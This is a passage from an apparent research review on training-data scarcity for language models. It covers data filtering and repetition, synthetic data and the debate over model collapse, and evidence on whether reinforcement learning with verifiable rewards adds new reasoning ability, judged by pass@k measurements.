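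The methods are therefore of limited use at the moment. A developer with 20 or more unique tokens per parameter can repeat the text a few times and still have little overfitting for strong weight decay to prevent. Strong weight decay should become more useful as compute grows faster than the supply of text. That supports the optimists' claim that better training can replace some of the missing text, but doing so takes a great deal of compute. How many years the savings in text would add to a forecast depends on how much of that compute developers can buy.

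### The price of filtering

Developers often filter a corpus by training a small classifier on examples of good text, scoring every page by its resemblance to them, and keeping only the highest-scoring pages. A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, so a training run has to start repeating it sooner.

Suppose a developer starts with 500 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the indexed web. The table shows how many times a model would train on the text that passes the filter, in a run as long as DeepSeek-V4's and in one ten times as long.

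| Share kept | Unique tokens | Epochs in a run of 33 trillion tokens | Epochs in a run of 330 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 trillion | less than 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 percent | 25 trillion | 1.3 | 13 |
| 1 percent | 5 trillion | 6.6 | 66 |

Keeping only the top 5 percent does almost no harm in the shorter training run. In the longer one, the text would be repeated well past the point where Chai and Xiong found repeated tokens to be worth half as much as fresh ones, and keeping 20 percent would probably be better. The best filter therefore depends on how much compute the developer plans to use. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) made this point with models that match images and text, and called the problem the "quality-quantity tradeoff".

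Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured the trade-off between selecting data more strictly and repeating it more often in language models. They scored web documents with an existing classifier and mixed the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent with unfiltered text. The top 1 percent held only 26 million tokens. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the top 5 percent gave the best results. After that the top 10 percent did better, and by 30 billion tokens its loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 percent. A run of that length would have repeated the top 1 percent about 115 times even if it had made up only a tenth of the mixture.

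The test should have favoured strict filtering, because the researchers measured loss on the text used to train the classifier. A broader selection resembles that text less, yet it still gave a lower loss once the strictly filtered text had to be repeated too often.

These results imply that the usable share of web text, estimated at 10 to 40 percent, grows with compute, because text that isn't worth including in a small run can be worth including in a large one. This helps a developer who is short of tokens, but the text added in each larger run tends to be worse than what the previous run used. A shortage of good text can therefore slow progress long before developers have used everything on the web.

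The price of text also affects how often it should be repeated. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) fitted a formula with separate terms for a model being too small, being trained too little, and overfitting. If text is free, the formula leads to the same choices as the 2022 law. As text becomes more expensive, it becomes better to train for more epochs on a smaller corpus. A developer who licenses books or pays experts to write would therefore repeat that material more times than ordinary web pages.

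### Repeating scarce text within a mixture

Developers rarely train on only one kind of text, and they can usefully repeat scarce text more times when they mix it with plenty of fresh text. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, of 101 to 805 million parameters, on such mixtures. In one series, they limited the German text to between 50 million and a billion tokens and added as much English as they needed. Depending on the corpus and the model, loss on German could keep falling until the model had trained on the German text 15 to 20 times. Results were similar for mathematics, scientific papers and other languages.

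The fresh English kept the model learning and made it harder to memorise the German. Larger models began to overfit after fewer repeats but reached a lower loss before overfitting. The German share had to stay small to avoid too much repetition. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5 percent for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million, which trained for longer.

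A developer can repeat examples of skilled work as well as text in rare languages, and can have a model reword them so that the repeats aren't identical. But the original supply still limits what repetition can add. Suppose a company collects a billion tokens of expert financial analysis and repeats them 15 times. The model then sees 15 billion tokens, less than 0.05 percent of a 33-trillion-token run, and they contain only methods that analysts in the collection already used.

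## Whether synthetic data can stand in for human data

Once a developer has repeated a corpus as often as is useful, it can use a model to write more training text. Developers already do this on a large scale, as the K2 Team did for K2-Horizon. Computing power is the only limit on the supply, so the size of the web would hardly matter if models learned as much from synthetic text as from human text. But synthetic text is useful only if it contains something that the next model couldn't learn as easily from the existing corpus.

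### Where the information comes from

The term "synthetic data" covers three practices, which get their information from different places.

A developer can prompt a model for text on a chosen subject. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a model write textbook chapters this way, using keywords from Common Crawl to vary the topics. Apart from the keywords, such a chapter contains only what the generator has learned or makes up. It can still teach a weaker model a great deal, as R1's solutions did. A developer who has the best model gains less, though clear explanations of facts the corpus mentions only in passing might make those facts easier for a model to recall.

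In rewriting, a model turns a human document into another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. The information comes from the document, and the model mainly rearranges it, though it may also drop some. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents rewritten in the style of Wikipedia averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection.

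A developer can also have a model write many candidates and keep only those that pass a check. The check adds information, as in the earlier experiment with programming puzzles. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can stop repeated training on synthetic data from making models worse. Reinforcement learning on checked answers relies on the same principle.

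### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models can degrade when each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of this "model collapse". In early collapse, models lose rare content, the "tails" of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The errors arise because a finite sample misses some of the content, a model may be too simple to represent the rest, and training may not find the best parameters.

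Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve, like people's heights, and each new "model" is a bell curve fitted to 100 samples from the previous one. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. Their variance, the average squared distance from the average, is therefore on average only 99 percent of the variance of the curve they came from:

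expected variance after k rounds = 0.99^k × original variance

After 100 rounds, about 37 percent of the variance remains. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The average stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in nearly all the others. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the expected standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shrinks geometrically even with the correction. With 100 samples, the expected standard deviation falls to about 78 percent of its original value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic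 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, since nobody can afford to train a series of large models many times.

Collapse is much slower with more data. With a million samples per round, the variance in the uncorrected case would take about 690,000 rounds to halve. But poor fitting speeds collapse up. When *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated the bell curve with random noise added to each fit, the tails disappeared rapidly.

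Rare items can disappear long before the variance collapses. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million documents, and once it is gone, later models can't recover it. According to a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), an item that appears 100 times in the original data is almost certain to survive ten rounds. For an item that appears once, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 10 percent on the chance of survival.

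Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and so on. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each round kept a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

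The version without original data was an unusually harsh test. The models also wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so tends to leave out unusual phrasing. A developer who wanted varied training data would choose a different method.

### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that synthetic text normally accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. The researchers trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. Loss on unseen stories rose from round to round when each new collection replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

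They explain the difference with a much simpler model, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replace the last, the expected error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, it is

error after n rounds = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The data added in round n make up only 1/n of the total, so their noise contributes only 1/n² as much squared error as the first round's noise. Added up over any number of rounds, these contributions never exceed 1.645 times the first round's.

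| Error as a multiple of the first model's | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each round's data replace the last | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's data, but more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The middle row shows that a larger synthetic corpus doesn't fully make up for discarding the original one.

This is a good reply to predictions of inevitable collapse, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can take the place of new human data. In the regression model, a developer who ignored the synthetic data would have the lowest error, 1. The language experiment was also an easy test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in simple language, so the corpus contained few rare facts that could be lost. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

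Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, contest the reassuring conclusion. They also analysed linear regression, but with a fixed share p of synthetic data in a corpus that keeps growing. When data are plentiful, the synthetic part adds an error of roughly

extra error ≈ p² × mismatch

The mismatch is how far the synthetic data depart from the real data. Adding more data in the same mixture can't remove the error this mismatch causes, so a larger corpus eventually stops helping, even if only 1 percent of it is synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse and report experiments with GPT-2 models that support the theory.

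The result is less alarming than it sounds because the extra error grows with the square of the synthetic share. A 1 percent share causes one ten-thousandth of the extra error that an entirely synthetic corpus would, and a 30 percent share causes 9 percent. The paper also counts data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. For example, ordinary web pages are synthetic if the developer wants a model that does well on medical exams. The theory therefore applies to any source that doesn't match the test data, and developers already train on many of those.

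Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

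Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, but they expect no catastrophic rise in error as long as training still includes human data. They calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which all variety disappears. Models would lose rare facts much sooner. Two of the four researchers also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it.

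Newer studies mostly examine the conditions under which models get worse. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of using the data. In the most realistic one, all data accumulated but each model trained on a sample of fixed size, since a developer can't afford to train on everything. The models' errors grew slowly instead of exploding. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on whether the sources of data are stable. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if that text came from a model with stable sources of its own.

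Researchers haven't settled how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed shares of human data don't prevent it but that sufficient human data can, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. In practice, a developer with trillions of tokens of stored human text needs to know whether adding synthetic text makes the next model better.

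### Rewritten web text in controlled tests

To test this, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web text with textbook chapters and two kinds of rewritten web pages, one in clear encyclopaedic English and one written as questions and answers. They measured loss on human-written text from many fields.

Rewritten text alone was no better than the original web text, and textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. But at the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times less training to reach the same loss as one trained on web text alone. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook pure web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and a mixture with two thirds remained worse.

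The often-quoted best share of synthetic data, about 30 percent, is approximate. The detailed search for the best mixture included 20 percent and 50 percent but nothing in between. For question-and-answer data, the best share fell from about 50 percent towards 30 percent as the models and corpora grew.

The 5- to 10-fold saving probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. The comparison text was unfiltered Common Crawl, and rewriting a badly written page achieves some of what filtering would. The saving also leaves out the computation used to write the synthetic text. The 7-billion-parameter generator uses about 14 billion operations to write each token, while a model with a billion parameters needs only 6 billion to train on it. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, writing the text would add much less computation relative to training.

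*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger comparison. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens and trained models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens each. They had small models rewrite web pages in four formats, then tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored 13.77 on average. Scores are low because the models are small.

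| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing web text with synthetic text helped in every format, although the difference for mathematics problems was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test that varied the share of synthetic text, the score peaked at 16.8 with a share of 60 to 80 percent, about twice what Kang and colleagues recommend.

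The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. One measured loss on human writing, which rises when a model learns another model's style, while the other used question benchmarks, where training on text that contains questions helps. In the Hugging Face tests, the table format, which ends each document with a question and its answer, raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points. That adds about 1.6 points to the average over 12 benchmarks. The same format lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. Some of the gain therefore comes from practice with the form of the test.

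Niklaus and colleagues also rewrote pages that a classifier had rated as having little educational value. A model trained on these pages in their original form scored 8.83, and one trained on highly rated pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with rewritten low-rated ones raised the score to 12.99. DCLM alone still did better, but the result suggests that rewriting can make use of pages that developers now discard. Even if rewriting made the whole indexed web usable, it would delay the shortage by less than two years.

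Both studies found that very large generators bring little benefit. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion-parameter one, but no further improvement with 70 billion. For most prompts in the Hugging Face study, a billion parameters was enough. This makes sense if the useful information comes from the original page, since the generator then only has to rearrange it. Rewriting with a small generator also takes little compute. Hugging Face produced its final dataset, FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours.

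Neither study tested what happens when a developer runs out of human text, because fresh web text was available throughout. The studies show that rewriting can improve the quality of a corpus, but they are weaker evidence that it can make up for a shortage of text. The largest model in either study had 6.2 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that larger models benefit less from a high share of synthetic data.

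Some claims about synthetic data come from companies that sell it or related services. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reported gains from a rewriting method called BeyondWeb in 2025. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of its prompts, they scored 13.73 and 13.01, no better than DCLM's score. These tests used a small generator and left out the rest of DatologyAI's process, so they don't refute the company's results, but they are a reason to wait for independent tests. Hugging Face also has an interest in FinePhrase, though it has published the data and code so that others can check.

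Developers' reports confirm that synthetic text is now common. Besides the K2-Horizon and Solar Open corpora, large examples include two trillion rephrased tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus and several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, both cited by Niklaus and colleagues. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 argue that textbook-style data improves reasoning in long training runs, but acknowledge that it can leave a model short of facts and more likely to invent them. The amount of synthetic text in use shows that developers think it is worth paying for, but not how good the same models would have been with human text alone.

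### Loss of variety

A synthetic corpus can be accurate and well written but still repeat the same few patterns. This can happen in the first round, before collapse over generations could occur. Researchers check for this repetition by counting distinct words, comparing the openings and lengths of documents, or calculating a Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a collection contains. For 100 texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they are completely unrelated.

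Niklaus and colleagues compared two generators of about the same size and found that the one that followed its prompt less reliably produced better training data. All 1,000 mathematics samples they examined from Alibaba's Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, as the prompt required, while only 68 percent of those from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, averaging 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49 for Qwen 3. In a sample of 10,000 texts per generator, 7,619 of Qwen 3's texts began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

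The researchers attribute the difference in results to variety. Across their tests, scores tended to be lower when formatting was more rigid, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). SmolLM2 had also trained on rewriting tasks, and most of its advantage came from reading comprehension, so variety may explain only part of that advantage.

The evidence from word counts is less clear. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. But Common Crawl didn't produce the best models, even though it had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely. The narrowing is more serious over several generations of models trained on earlier models' output. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites 2024 work by Guo and colleagues in which the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings all declined.

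Checking the output can make this problem worse. Suppose a developer generates many samples from a bell curve and keeps only the 5 percent with the highest values. Those samples have 14 percent of the original variance, so one round of strict selection removes more variety than 100 rounds of refitting the curve to 100 samples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated repeated selection of the top 5 percent and found that generating more samples didn't prevent the collapse. Accepting every correct answer does less damage than keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

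The amount of data per round also matters. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained repeatedly on their own solutions to mathematics problems, filtered by a reward score. Performance first improved and then declined when the amount of data stayed the same each round. When the amount grew, performance generally kept improving, although it sometimes declined after very long fine-tuning.

The most useful way to preserve variety is probably to start from different human documents, because each brings its own subject and details. In the Hugging Face study, adding ordinary web text restored much of the common-sense ability that models lacked when trained on synthetic text alone. Developers can also vary the prompts and formats or use several generators. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for using different models. None of these methods can supply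 a skill missing from both the documents and the generators, such as the analyst's unrecorded steps, unless someone can check attempts at it.

### AI-written text on the open web

Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally, because people publish it online. In February 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, the models would generate about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek-V4's training set. Most of this text presumably stays in private conversations, but even a small part would add noticeably to the web.

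Synthetic text is difficult to remove from a crawl. Web pages rarely carry reliable labels of who or what wrote them, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of model collapse give no method for determining whether an unlabelled corpus contains synthetic text. DeepSeek's filters remove some machine-generated pages, but well-edited ones are harder to recognise. Those pages may also do the least harm, because a person has selected and corrected the text before publishing it.

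Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading laboratories have already collected text from before AI writing became common, so they don't need to rush to save it. The stock of human text also grows so slowly that losing all the new text would hardly change when developers run short.

The loss would matter more for what models know about the present. Old crawls contain nothing about recent events, new software or new research, so developers have to rely on new pages for these subjects. If many of those pages paraphrase one another, a crawl can grow by trillions of tokens while adding few new facts, and software that removes exact duplicates won't catch the paraphrases. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable for this reason. Companies with many users can collect such records themselves, an option that developers who depend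 on public crawls don't have.

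## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what is already there

Like checked synthetic data, reinforcement learning gets new information from testing a model's attempts, so it might keep improving models after human text runs out. But a check can only reward attempts that the model already makes. If training only makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, the gains will end once it is reliable at all of those things, and post-training couldn't make up for missing pretraining data for long. If training also adds abilities, post-training could make up for the missing data for much longer.

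### How a model learns from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats a short loop:

1. The model writes several attempts at one task, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests.
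3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes this loop in general form. The comparison with the group average comes from an algorithm called GRPO, which is now the standard choice, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With GRPO, the developer doesn't need a second model to predict how well each attempt should do.

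Suppose two of eight attempts at a task succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so each attempt counts as 0 and the parameters don't change. The model therefore learns nothing from tasks it always fails or always solves.

Larger groups make hard tasks more useful. If a model solves a task in 2 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

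1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

A single success among 64 attempts counts as about +0.98, as much as the 63 failures combined. The model can learn from a group that contains both a success and a failure, and the table shows how often this happens.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

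### Measuring what a model can reach

To find out whether training adds abilities, researchers compare a model before and after it, giving both versions many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The score on a test is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

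pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts in which none is correct.

Pass@k with a large k measures how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 10 percent of its attempts, and training raises the rate to 60 percent on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 42 percent, but the number of problems the model can solve at all falls from ten to seven.

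| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 42% | 70% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve three problems that it could solve before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Two other trained models led their base models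 by nearly 30 percent on the first attempt but still fell behind after more attempts. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. They concluded that current RLVR makes models find correct solutions more often but doesn't give them new ways to reason. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 supplied solutions that the smaller model couldn't find.

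Other work supports the view that training draws out existing ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites Karan and Du, who matched the performance of RLVR without further training by resampling a base model's answers to favour likely ones. It also cites Venhoff and colleagues, who found that the internal activity patterns associated with reasoning already exist in base models. They argue that post-training mainly teaches a model when to use these patterns.

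### Lucky guesses

A large k can overstate a base model's ability, because many attempts give it many chances to guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Guessing helps a base model more than a trained one, because a trained model's answers vary less, and further attempts don't help if they repeat the same wrong answer.

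Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model rarely solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were five of six and four of six. Guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. The base models also caught up with the trained models on programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

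### Retests and longer training

One objection is that the training runs were too short. Researchers at Nvidia made this argument in 2025 with ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) independently tested ProRL and three other models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the evaluation's other problem sets. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, each of up to about 32,000 tokens.

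| Trained model | Parameters | pass@1, before and after | Change at 1 attempt | Change at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 60%, 72% | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 60%, 68% | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 74%, 80% | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 74%, 78% | +3.7 | −0.1 |

ProRL gained the most on the first attempt but fell behind its starting model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Longer training hadn't widened the range of competition problems it could solve. Neither of the larger models showed a statistically supported loss, so the narrowing doesn't happen in every model.

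All four starting models had already learned from R1's solutions, so their "before" scores include abilities that R1 developed through reinforcement learning. Competition mathematics is also among the subjects that pretraining covers best, so ProRL might have gained more on unfamiliar tasks.

Yang also showed that some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. Four of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study appeared to fall behind their base models, but only one of these results passed a strict test. It passed narrowly, and failed after correction for the number of comparisons. The losses may still be real, because a test on 1,000 problems can easily miss a small one. The 8,000-token limit on answers also affected the results, cutting off 30.6 percent of the answers from DeepScaleR's starting model but only 12.2 percent of DeepScaleR's own. Unfinished answers count as wrong,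 so part of DeepScaleR's apparent advantage came from writing shorter answers.

Yang's own training runs clearly showed the narrowing. On 3,000 new problems, four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The same model trained on examples instead stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

The losses came from a small share of problems. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved the first in 105 and the second in none. Across the models, 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the starting model could solve collapsed like the second, as the trained model settled on one wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. Among problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, success rates typically rose two- to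 sevenfold for those that didn't collapse.

### Gains that the average conceals

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training tends to lower pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

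Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

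When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This is an apparent exception to the rule that a model learns nothing from tasks it never solves. The method gave every failure a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group average, so the model could learn to avoid its usual wrong answers, which left more probability for other answers.

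A method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent. But AIME has 30 problems, so the improvement is only three problems. Chance also affects such counts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 40 percent chance of solving it within 256.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance of losses and gains. After ordinary GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4 percent. With a modified version of GRPO, it lost 2.8 percent and gained 6.3 percent. The narrowing therefore depends partly on the training method and doesn't prove that the base model sets a fixed limit. However, the gains on standard mathematics tests are small, and these studies used small models.

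### Combining known skills

Nobody outside a developer's team knows everything a model saw in pretraining, so it's hard to prove that an ability is new. Researchers therefore invent tasks and control which parts a model has learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict the results of individual operations on strings of characters. Reinforcement learning then taught it combinations it had never seen, and it could combine more operations than it had practised. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce these results. When reinforcement learning covered only single operations, the model became good at those but still couldn't combine them.

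Other attempts failed when the model had not first seen examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples it didn't improve, although it had already learned every part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on chains of four string operations stayed below 3 percent. Training on examples raised accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent.

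*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings: one moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning to practise combining them. The table gives their pass@1 on new combinations before and after that practice.

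| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma improved without examples because it could already solve a few of the practice problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, and training built on those successes. The other two models had no correct solutions to reinforce until they saw examples. In the models that had seen a few examples, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems they could solve as well as their reliability. With 300 examples, the share of problems the last model solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 53 to 97 percent.

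Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found the same dependence in models they had pretrained themselves. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percent. These results suggest that base models catch up with trained ones in ordinary mathematics because pretraining covers it well, and that reinforcement learning can add ability on tasks slightly beyond what a model can already do.

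If that holds more widely, a developer with enough tasks could keep adding ability by making them harder as the model improves. However, the tasks need to be whole ones, according to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to insert and delete items in lists, trees and similar structures. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on long sequences of them, but training on sequences improved both. Learning to enter spreadsheet formulas one at a time may therefore do little to teach a model an analyst's whole job.

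The same approach works on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that each answer became part of the next question. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two solved 74 percent of chains of three, compared with 46 percent when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers and new kinds of expression, though some structures remained difficult.

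These are all combinations of known skills. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on the individual mathematical skills they had practised, but they usually failed when a problem needed two of those skills together and scored near zero when it needed a different kind of approach. A teacher can help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families after targeted guidance from a teacher, followed by reinforcement learning. But some of the new ability then comes from the guidance, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

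### Transfer to other tasks

Even if reinforcement learning adds skills, how well it can replace missing text depends on how far those skills transfer to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to combine operations in one artificial task could combine operations in another without practising combinations there, as long as it already knew the second task's individual operations.

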